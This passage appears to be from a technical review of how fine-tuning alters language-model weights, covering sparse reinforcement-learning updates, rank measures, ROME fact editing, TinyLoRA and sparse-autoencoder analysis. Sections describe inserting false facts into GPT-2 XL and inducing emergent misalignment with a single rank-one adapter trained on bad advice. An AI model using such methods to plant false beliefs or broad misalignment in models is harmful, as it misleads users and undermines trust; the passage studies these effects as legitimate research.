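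However, the near-identity of the final weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because the frozen weights match automatically: they are the ones that full training didn't change. If the lists were about as long as in the released DPO and PRIME models, which changed 18.6% and 23% of their weights, then roughly a third of the trained weights under DPO and two fifths under PRIME ended more than 10⁻⁵ apart. Agreement to within 10⁻⁴ is also hard to interpret without knowing how many weights moved that far during training.

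### Random subsets also suffice

Other sets of weights can also suffice, so the fact that the changed weights suffice doesn't show that they are special. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a random 1% of a model's weights and froze the rest. They drew 20 such subsets for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and nearly all of them matched or beat full training on two mathematics benchmarks. Pairs of subsets shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights.

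Training only about 0.05% of the weights still performed nearly as well as full training, but performance collapsed below about 0.01%. The comparison is not quite even, because runs on the 1% subsets used a learning rate 100 times that of full training, and restricted runs broke down more often. The largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the success of so many unrelated subsets makes it hard to argue that only the weights that change in ordinary training could carry the new skill.

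The proposed explanation resembles the 4 × 4 example, in which a single weight affected every feature. If an improvement requires changing the model's behaviour along r directions, and nearly every weight contributes a little to each of them, then training almost any set of more than r weights should be enough. For one task, Adewuyi and colleagues estimated r at about 44 in a model with 490 million weights. But that model already performed worse when only about 49,000 weights were trainable, roughly a thousand times r, so the explanation is incomplete.

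The choice of weights makes some difference. Training random subsets worked better than training only the first or only the last layer. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several fixed subsets of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using only the original weights to choose them. One subset was the "principal weights", the positions with the largest values in a low-rank approximation of the weight matrix.

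| Weights trained | Share of weights | Mean accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% |

The best-chosen subset of that size beat the random one by less than a percentage point, and by about 1.5 points after longer training. Some weights are apparently easier to train than others, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the skill is stored in them.

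### Why scattered changes have nearly full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues take the updates' high rank to mean that the changed weights span almost everything their matrices can represent. This is true algebraically, but nearly any scattered set of changes would also have high rank.

A d × d update can have full rank even if many of its entries are zero. Suppose we can pick d nonzero entries so that no two share a row or a column. Their product, up to sign, is one term of the determinant. The other terms can cancel it only if the values satisfy an exact equation. Values that vary independently and continuously almost never do, so the determinant is almost always nonzero and the update has full rank.

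Such a choice is possible even when few entries change. In a large random pattern, it becomes possible at almost the same density at which every row and column contains at least one nonzero entry, about (ln d)/d. For d = 4,096, that is 0.2% of the entries. At 0.5%, each row has about 20 nonzero entries, and the chance that any row or column is empty is about 1 in 100,000. Even the sparsest update in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison changed 4%.

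Low rank is the special case, because it requires the entries to fit together exactly. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has rank one only if ad = bc. Dropping small entries is enough to break such relations. Take v = (8, 4, 2, 1) and the rank-one update vvᵀ, and set every entry below 8 to zero, as a tolerance would:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vvᵀ | 64 32 16 8 | 32 16 8 4 | 16 8 4 2 | 8 4 2 1 | 1 |
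| Entries below 8 removed | 64 32 16 8 | 32 16 8 0 | 16 8 0 0 | 8 0 0 0 | 4 |

Six of the 16 weights now count as unchanged, and the rank has risen from the minimum to the maximum. But those six entries held only 0.8% of the sum of squares, and a single pair of input and output directions still accounts for more than 99% of the remaining sum of squares. A sparse, full-rank update can therefore be very close to a change that reads one direction and writes one direction, or it can be a set of thousands of unrelated changes with the same rank.

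High rank does rule out one kind of localization, in which all the changes lie in a handful of neurons. The rank of a matrix can't exceed the number of rows or the number of columns with nonzero entries. In Llama 3 8B, an MLP layer has 14,336 neurons and the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. If the update to a matrix between them has 99% of the maximum rank, it changes weights for at least 4,000 neurons and almost every coordinate of the stream. Most of those neurons may still have changed very little.

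A rank figure is also hard to interpret without a random baseline. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and compared the update with the difference between two random initializations of the same model. Altaf measured rank by counting the singular values that were at least 1% of the largest. The update had 97.3% of full rank and the random difference had 99.6%, so this measure barely distinguishes the two.

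The update had a much lower stable rank than the noise. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one, so it is low when one direction dominates. As a share of the maximum, it was 0.097 for the update and 0.436 for the noise. The top direction held 4.2% of the update's sum of squares, against 0.6% for the noise. Both measures are correct. The update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and counting gives each weak direction the same weight as the strongest. Mukherjee and colleagues report such a count but, as Altaf points out, don't state its tolerance. For a sparse update, the natural baseline would be a matrix with random values in the same positions, which by the argument above would also have nearly full rank.

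A low stable rank would not identify a function either. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, no better than guessing. The stable ranks of the two updates were nearly the same, at 0.053 and 0.055, so an update can be about as concentrated whether or not the model has learned the preferences. Both models were small, and the study's only reinforcement learning update, from OLMo 2, was too slight to support a conclusion.

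### Rotating a model before training it

The recurrence of the changed weights is harder to dismiss. Zhu and colleagues confirmed it with a stricter measure, which counts any difference in a weight's stored value as a change. They found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

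They then compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each matrix in one layer, they divided the number of weights that both runs in a pair had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

The shared changes formed stripes along the rows of the attention layer's query, key and value matrices, and along the columns of its output matrix. Each of these rows and columns corresponds to one internal coordinate of an attention head. A row of the value matrix, for example, computes one such coordinate, and a column of the output matrix takes one as input. In the query and output matrices, the pattern was much weaker along the coordinates of the residual stream. So the changes were more common in certain coordinates inside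 the heads, and for each of these they spread widely across the residual stream's coordinates.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the pretrained weights. Updates fell on principal weights less often than chance would predict, and on small weights more often. This weakens the comparison with chance, which assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. If small weights are more likely to register a change in any run, the sets of weights changed in two runs will overlap more than that assumption predicts, even if the models learn unrelated things.

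To test their explanation, they changed a model's stored weights without changing its function. They applied the same rotation to the values in every attention head and adjusted the output matrix to cancel it, which is possible because no nonlinearity lies between the values and the output matrix. In a second intervention, they reordered the heads, keeping each head's weights together.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated and reordered the heads in layer 20, only rotated those in layer 25, and left all other layers unchanged. They then trained this modified model with reinforcement learning and compared the positions of its changed weights with those from a run on the ordinary model. A second run on the ordinary model served as a control.

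In the two altered layers, the overlap fell to the level expected by chance. In all the untouched layers it remained high.

The altered model computed exactly the same outputs as the original at the start of training, but training changed weights in different positions. This is strong evidence that the positions depend on the basis, meaning the particular weight values that implement the model's function, and not on the function alone. Runs that begin from the same model share those values even if their seeds, data or algorithms differ, which is enough to make their changed weights overlap.

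The rotation preserves the singular values and the feature couplings but destroys the relation between the weights and the stored axes, including which entries are large and which are small. Zhu and colleagues describe this intervention as disrupting the model's geometry, so the "geometry" that steers the changes must include the choice of coordinates.

The overlap of positions doesn't show whether the two models learned the same thing. One could test this by rotating the new update back and comparing it with the original update as a whole. If they matched, training would have made the same change to the function in different coordinates. Plain gradient descent would do this, as the thought experiment in the first section showed. But Zhu and colleagues used a variant of Adam, which could have led the rotated layers to a different solution.

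Layer 25 is also better evidence than layer 20. If the changes in layer 20 simply moved with the reordered heads, the overlap at the old positions would drop even though the same heads had changed. Layer 25 was rotated instead, which doesn't simply relabel the heads.

The test covers two layers of one model and rotates only coordinates inside attention heads. It doesn't address MLP neurons, where the architecture singles out the axes. A recurring set of changed neurons could still be a meaningful unit there, though the high rank of the updates suggests the set would have to be large.

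### Same positions, different directions

Two runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Rotating both updates together doesn't change their cosine similarity, but it can change how much the positions of their changed weights overlap. For two pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning from a common starting point, the updates were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer.

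The 7-billion-parameter pair shows how this can happen despite the overlap. One run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other changed 23.3%, so about 3.3% would have changed in both by chance. The actual overlap was 11.5% of the weights, or four fifths of those the first run changed. But the two changes had opposite signs at 49% of these shared positions, about the rate expected by chance.

This does not hold for every pair. For a mathematics model and a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters each, the signs differed at only about 10% of the shared positions.

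Wu and colleagues tested whether such models could be merged by combining their updates. Averaging the weights of the 7-billion-parameter pair gave 82.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This was lower than the scores of the two models (87.3% and 90.8%) and of the model they both started from (86.0%). Averaging two models from supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 86.8% and 86.2% to 94.2%. Wu and colleagues infer that separate reinforcement learning runs find different shortcuts to the same skill. If the shared weights held one common mechanism, averaging should have done less damage.

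Runs with perpendicular updates may still have learned the same function, because different weight changes can have similar effects on behaviour, as the random subsets suggest. The cosine also covers the whole update, so larger differences between the runs could hide a small part that they share.

Altaf's comparison of the strongest directions shows that such a shared part can exist. Between two DPO runs with different seeds, the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix had an average overlap of 0.28. An overlap of 1 means that the directions span the same space, and random directions give 0.02 to 0.04. But the overlap was also 0.27 between the run on real preferences and the run with half of the preference labels swapped. These two runs used the same questions and answers, but only the run on real preferences learned them. The overlap in this case therefore seems to come mostly from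 the starting model and the training text, and very little from the preferences.

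## Rank-one updates: every weight changes, one direction is read

Reinforcement learning often changes few weights in many directions. A rank-one update u vᵀ does the reverse: it usually changes every weight in a matrix but reads only one direction. For an input x, it changes the layer's output by

u vᵀx = (v·x) u

The number v·x sets how far the output moves along u, and its sign sets which way.

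In GPT-2 XL, the matrix that maps an MLP layer's hidden activations to the residual stream has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. A rank-one update uvᵀ to this matrix has no effect on inputs perpendicular to v. Those inputs span 6,399 of the 6,400 dimensions, but hardly any real input is exactly perpendicular to v. Even a random direction typically has a cosine similarity with v of about 1/80 in magnitude. How much the update affects other inputs therefore depends on the choice of v.

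### ROME: choosing the direction to read

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) calculated v directly instead of training it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one fact at a time, for example by making the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris. It treats the output matrix W of a middle MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector of the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. The value is the output the layer adds to the residual stream for that key.

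ROME first searches for a new value y that makes the model predict "Paris" when y replaces the layer's normal output. A penalty discourages any y that changes the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a". The edited matrix must then satisfy (W + ΔW)k = y, so ΔWk = y − Wk.

Infinitely many updates meet this condition, and ROME takes the one that disturbs other keys least. Let the columns of K be the keys of many other inputs, so that ‖ΔWK‖² is the total squared disturbance. To minimize it under the condition, we set the derivative of

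½‖ΔWK‖² − Λᵀ(ΔWk − (y − Wk))

with respect to ΔW to zero. The vector Λ holds one multiplier for each coordinate of the output. With C = KKᵀ, this gives ΔW C = Λkᵀ. C is symmetric and, given enough varied keys, invertible, so

ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Inserting this into the condition gives Λ = (y − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Meng and colleagues start from a slightly different objective, in which W already stores its old values with the least possible squared error, and reach the same formula. The update's rank-one form follows from changing the output for one key while disturbing the rest as little as possible, without being imposed as a constraint.

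In the notation of this section, u is Λ, which points from the old output to the new one, and v is C⁻¹k. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. It records how active each neuron tends to be and which neurons are active together. For any other key k′, the edit adds y − Wk multiplied by

(kᵀC⁻¹k′)/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

This fraction is 1 for k itself. Without C⁻¹ it would be (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk).

A layer with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose the first neuron is usually ten times as active as the second and the two vary independently, so C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For an edit with k = (1, 1), C⁻¹k is (0.01, 1).

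| Input | Response if v is proportional to k | Response if v is proportional to C⁻¹k |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| (10, 1), a typical input | 5.5 | 1.09 |

C⁻¹ nearly removes the response to the busy neuron but strengthens the response to the quiet one. This moves the interference to kinds of input that are rare in the text used to estimate C.

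If C contains averages over keys, the mean squared response to other keys is 1/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Averaged over all keys, kᵀC⁻¹k equals the number of neurons. In GPT-2 XL, a subject with this average value has a typical response to other inputs of 1/√6,400, or 1/80, similar to the overlap between random directions.

The direction the edit reads also differs from the key that triggers it. In the example, the cosine similarity between k and C⁻¹k is only 0.71. To find out what a rank-one update responds to, we therefore have to look for inputs with a large v·x, because the feature direction closest to v may not be the one that triggers the update.

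### Side effects of an edit

Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. They also asked about related subjects for which the old answer was still correct.

| | Prefers new answer | Prefers it when reworded | Prefers true answer for related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
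| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Both methods change one layer, but fine-tuning also affected related subjects far more often than the rank-one update did. The rank-one update was more selective because of the direction chosen, not because of how many weights changed or where they were.

A successful edit doesn't show that the original fact was stored in the edited matrix. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact. Restoring activations in a corrupted run had its strongest effect at layer 15, but edits generalized best at layer 18.

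Some edits do far more damage than these averages suggest. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for examining edits, describes one that used the prompt "China is located on the continent of" to change the answer to Antarctica. This edit raised the model's perplexity 50-fold, while changing Germany's capital to Paris did no comparable harm. For the China edit, the denominator in the formula for Λ and the size of the update were both about a thousandfold outside their normal ranges.

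A denominator close to zero makes the update very large. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, traces ROME's collapse to inconsistent key vectors and reports that a corrected version, r-ROME, fixes it. The derivation above uses the same k throughout. If a program instead uses the averaged key in one place and a single prompt's key in another, the denominator kᵀC⁻¹k becomes a product of two different keys and can be close to zero. This probably explains why "China" caused trouble at the start of its prompt. The first token has an unusual representation, as the attention sinks in the second section showed, while averaging over preceding texts gives a key for a later position.

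Even an edit that does no such damage can work differently than intended. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that ROME and MEMIT, a related method for inserting many facts, succeed by drawing excess attention, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it. Blocking some of the model's weights with a sparse mask recovered original facts, including ones not used to train the mask. ROME succeeded less often when the mask was active during editing. The changed matrix belongs to an MLP layer, but the edit's effect depends on attention. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the excess attention makes edits affect unrelated facts.

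### One adapter and broad misalignment

In a trained update, the optimizer chooses v, and the training doesn't require the update to leave other inputs unaffected. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of an update affecting other inputs. Betley and colleagues discovered it in models trained to write insecure code, which then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

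They found that one rank-one LoRA adapter on the output matrix of a single MLP layer in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was enough. That matrix has 5,120 rows and 13,824 columns, so the adapter trains 18,944 numbers and can change about 71 million weights. For any input, however, it can only add a positive or negative multiple of a single direction u to the layer's output.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a single rank-one adapter, using the same model and risky financial advice. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a second model judge them. Misalignment rose sharply during training. They then trained on good financial advice, and as few as 40 examples seemed to remove the misalignment and even protect the model against more bad advice.

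But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Part of what the training changed may therefore have been tied to a surface property of the text. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's direction turns suddenly during training. Rao and colleagues saw this turn in the first round of training but not in later ones, and it didn't consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

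If misalignment were one feature, the same direction should control it in models trained on different data. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction by subtracting the mean activation during aligned answers from the mean during misaligned ones. If d is this difference scaled to length one, replacing each activation x with x − (d·x)d removes the component along d. Removing a direction found in one model suppressed misalignment in models trained on other datasets and with higher-rank adapters. The directions from different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

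This is good evidence for a shared direction, but the datasets had something else in common: all of them consisted of requests for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried datasets in other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Even rewriting the medical data as code, with the same content, lowered the similarity to 0.46 in a Qwen model. They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice:

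| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

Removing the insecure-code direction hardly changed the medical direction, because the two are nearly perpendicular. The removal must have disturbed something else that had been suppressing misalignment. This result comes from a single pair of models with a low starting rate, but it is enough to refute the claim that one direction controls emergent misalignment in general. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that models trained on similar kinds of advice use similar directions.

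Other results also suggest that misalignment has several parts. The smallest model that Soligo and colleagues studied closely had nine rank-one adapters. Six contributed to general misalignment, and two contributed mainly to misalignment in the training domain. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight updates themselves and found that updates from different narrow tasks share low-dimensional subspaces, not just one direction.

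In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced part of the effect to attention heads. They trained three rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of prompts. For each model, they selected the five heads that moved activations most towards its misalignment direction and replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's. On nine test prompts, misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models.

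Misalignment may not be one behaviour either. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds separately in models trained on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could differ widely in which kinds they showed. A rank-one adapter can therefore trigger emergent misalignment without isolating a single "misalignment" feature. It adds one direction to the residual stream, and the existing computations in every later layer can respond to that direction.

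### Trainable numbers, changed weights and affected features

Reports of very small updates often give the number of trained parameters, which differs from both the number of changed weights and the number of affected features. Trained parameters are the values the optimizer can set independently, and a single one can control changes throughout a model.

The most extreme example comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the two strongest terms in the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix. These supply two fixed input directions (the columns of V), two fixed output directions (the columns of U) and two singular values (the diagonal of Σ). The update is

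ΔW = UΣ(c₁P₁ + … + cₘPₘ)Vᵀ

where the Pᵢ are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices and training sets only the coefficients cᵢ. Several matrices can share the same coefficients. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 matrices to adapt, so the 13 parameters probably correspond to one coefficient for each group of up to 16 matrices.

Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) brought this model to 91% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and, citing earlier work, as 88.2% in another. The gain from training on harder problems is clearer. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with full training, so training 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training.

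Three ways of training small updates to the same model show how far the counts can diverge. Like TinyLoRA, the earlier method LoRA-XS uses fixed singular directions, but it trains the small matrix between them directly. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports the number of trained parameters for rank-one LoRA and LoRA-XS.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Numbers trained | Weights that can change | Input directions read |
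|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA | 13 | 6.5 billion | 392, fixed in advance |
| LoRA-XS, rank one | 196 | 6.5 billion | 196, fixed in advance |
| LoRA, rank one | 2.5 million | 6.5 billion | 196, learned |
| Full training | 7.6 billion | 7.6 billion | No limit from the method |

The first three methods can change every entry of every adapted matrix, although 16-bit storage would round away many of the smallest changes. TinyLoRA trains the fewest parameters but reads twice as many directions as rank-one LoRA. The table has no column for affected features because they can't be determined from any of the other columns.

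Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems, so training only has to change its style, for example by making it write longer answers. The result's dependence on the model and the training method supports this. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83% on GSM8K, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance. If so, the 13 numbers adjust how the model uses abilities stored elsewhere, and finding those numbers does not locate the abilities.

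### How many directions a learned update needs

TinyLoRA fixes its directions in advance. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, instead learned the directions during training and then asked how many were needed. Their method, Learned-Basis LoRA, first trains an ordinary adapter BA. It then rewrites B as UC, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, freezes U, and continues to train C and A. After that, the adapter can write only along the directions learned in the first stage.

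They applied adapters to the query, attention-output and MLP-output matrices in the last four layers of two 3-billion-parameter models. On GSM8K, the Qwen model scored 32.4% before training and 61.3% with an ordinary adapter. Keeping only the part of that adapter's update that wrote along the learned directions gave 53.1%. This part held 95.9% of the squared size of the adapter's B matrices. The remaining 4.1% gave 29.3% on its own, no better than the untrained model. Removing it from the full update still lowered the score by eight points, so part of an update can matter in combination with the rest even if it doesn't help alone.

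Sato and colleagues then kept only the top two, four or eight directions in each matrix and continued training. Keeping two or four gave the best score in all twelve cases. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 55.5% with two directions, 54.9% with four and 53.5% with eight. The test sets had at most 256 questions, so these differences are too small to show that two directions are better than eight, but two evidently do about as well. The smallest version still writes along two directions in each of 12 matrices, or 24 in all. When they instead ranked directions across the whole model, they generally needed more than two or four to keep the adapter's benefit.

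The individual directions are harder to identify. A rank-one update determines u and v up to a rescaling of one against the other, whatever coordinates we use. With rank two this is no longer true. The sum u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ is equal to

½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

so the same update splits into different pairs of directions, and the weights alone don't favour either split. Sato and colleagues met this problem in practice. Removing a single direction lowered the Qwen model's GSM8K score by as much as 14.3 points, but tests with a rotated basis gave mixed results. They therefore don't claim that their directions are the only correct ones.

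Training doesn't require the exact learned subspace either. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) tested LoRA adapters with fixed output directions. Directions perpendicular to the learned ones recovered only 18% of the benefit of learning the directions freely, which could be due to chance. Directions whose squared cosine with the learned ones was one quarter recovered 91% on one task and 87% on another. Partial overlap was enough because training could adjust the rest of the adapter.

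### One direction can read many features

Even a single, exactly known direction need not correspond to one feature. A rank-one update changes the coupling from an input feature f to an output feature g by

gᵀ(u vᵀ)f = (g·u)(v·f)

Suppose the features are perpendicular, v is the sum of n input features, and u is the sum of m output features. The update then changes n × m couplings. Rank one doesn't limit how many couplings can change, but it limits how independently they can change, because every input feature must affect the output features in the same proportions. In superposition, the interference estimated earlier also adds small changes to many other couplings.

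Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, examined what learned directions read in practice. They trained a rank-one adapter on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three tests. On competition mathematics problems, for example, the score rose from 23.3% to 50.0% with the adapters, compared with 60.0% after full fine-tuning.

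At every token, each of the 448 adapters reduces its input to one number, v·x. For each adapter, Ward and colleagues collected the texts where this number was largest and had a language model judge whether they shared one clear meaning. Only 22% of the directions were cleanly interpretable in this way, about the same share as among ordinary MLP neurons. One of these directions responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step, and another responded to single-letter variables in mathematics.

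They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers together. It found about 2,000 active latents, and the language model judged 62% of them to have one clear meaning. On this evidence, most of the adapters' directions mix several features, and many features are spread over several adapters, though the exact count depends on the autoencoder's size and training. Attempts to steer the model along individual adapter directions were inconclusive. A noticeable effect required more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to write "Wait" repeatedly. The texts that activate a direction therefore suggest what it reads, but they don't establish how it affects the model's behaviour.

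## Counting changed features with sparse autoencoders

To count changed features, researchers compare what two models represent when they read the same text. They run the base model and the fine-tuned one on it, record the residual stream at the same layer and token in both, and encode both activations with the same SAE. For an activation h, the SAE computes

z = σ(Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c

Each row of E is the direction one latent reads, and the corresponding column of D is the direction it writes. The function σ sets small values to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Because the SAE stays fixed, each latent reads the same direction in both models. One can then compute the cosine similarity between the two models' latent activations, rank the latents by how much they changed, or count those that switched on or off.

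Counting changed latents differs from counting the features an update touches, which the first section defined using the couplings of a single matrix. A latent in layer 20 can change because fine-tuning altered a weight in layer 3. A changed coupling has no effect on the latents if its input feature never occurs in the chosen text.

### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used this method on Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. He trained all its weights separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The SAEs came from Google, which had trained them on the original model. With the largest, which has 262,144 latents, the cosine similarities between the original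 and the fully fine-tuned model were:

| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the features change a lot even though the activations stay stable. But two activation vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length.

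The thresholds in the SAE can also exaggerate the change. Chopra's SAEs set a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose four latents have a threshold of 1:

| | Values before the threshold | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.05, 1.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.05, 1.05, 0, 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.05, 0.95, 1.05, 0.95 | 1.05, 0, 1.05, 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 0.5 |

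Changing two values by 0.1 each cut the similarity in half. The obvious control is to add a random vector of the same length as the real change and measure how far the latent similarity falls. Chopra reports no such test, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning.

Even a change that teaches the model nothing can affect some latents much more than others. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed up to 60% of the weights of three small language models and found that rarely active latents survived far better than frequently active ones. An uneven pattern of changed latents therefore does not by itself show that training targeted those features.

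Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disrupted features unrelated to the task. He computed the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original model's activations along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. For directions that switched unusually many latents, he had a language model classify the published descriptions of the ten latents that switched most often. After training on MultiNLI, 40% of these latents in layer 22 concerned program code, although the task involves no code.

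That 40% is four latents out of ten. The totals don't measure how many features changed, because the method always takes ten latents per direction. Safety training switched 30 latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, which means only that three directions passed Chopra's cutoff in layer 7 and one did in layer 22. Chopra infers from these totals that safety training acts unusually early in the network.

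### A quarter of the change in 100 latents

In other results, the change looks much more concentrated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and compared the latents in layer 25. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Those 100 are 0.35% of the SAE's 28,672 latents, so their share was about 70 times what it would be if the change were spread evenly.

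The change is clearly concentrated, but three quarters of it lies outside those 100 latents. An even spread is also a weak baseline. Most latents are inactive in both models on any given text, so the change must be in the others. A better baseline would be the 100 most active latents' share of all activity. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the latents with the raw coordinates of the activations, where the change was more even, but raw coordinates are nearly always active.

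They then set the most-changed latents to zero, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell quickly. Zeroing randomly chosen latents did little harm. This shows that the model needs the changed latents for mathematics. But it scored 74.7% before fine-tuning and 81.3% afterwards, so these latents may support the ability it already had rather than the improvement. Many of the random latents would also have been inactive on mathematical text, so a fairer control would zero latents that are as active on that text as the changed ones.

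In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze the model and trained only small added layers, which read 3,000 latents at each of five depths. When the layers read latents that the researchers expected fine-tuning to change, accuracy rose to 76.9%, a third as much as with full fine-tuning. When they read random latents, accuracy fell slightly, to 74.0%.

They had predicted these latents without fine-tuning the model, by putting two worked solutions in the prompt and recording which latents changed. Of the 100 that changed most, 57 were also among the top 100 after fine-tuning. A prompt can therefore produce much of the same feature change without changing any weights. Fine-tuning may partly have made the model use, by default, features that a suitable prompt already activates.

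### Crosscoders and the appearance of new features

An SAE trained on the base model has no latents for features that first appear in fine-tuning. A crosscoder addresses this by learning one dictionary from both models. Its encoder takes both activations and computes a single list of latent strengths fⱼ, but each latent has two output directions, one per model:

ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + c_chat

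If dⱼ_base has length zero and dⱼ_chat does not, latent j helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many such latents are by-products of the training penalty, although researchers had interpreted them as concepts learned in fine-tuning.

Early crosscoders added a penalty of fⱼ(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖) for each latent to keep few latents active. Suppose both models represent a concept along a direction of length one. A shared latent with strength f has a penalty of f(1 + 1) = 2f. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a total penalty of f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1), which is also 2f. Because the penalties are equal, training may produce the pair instead of the shared latent, and the chat model's latent then looks like a new concept. Minder and colleagues found such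 pairs, in which the two latents had a cosine similarity of 1.

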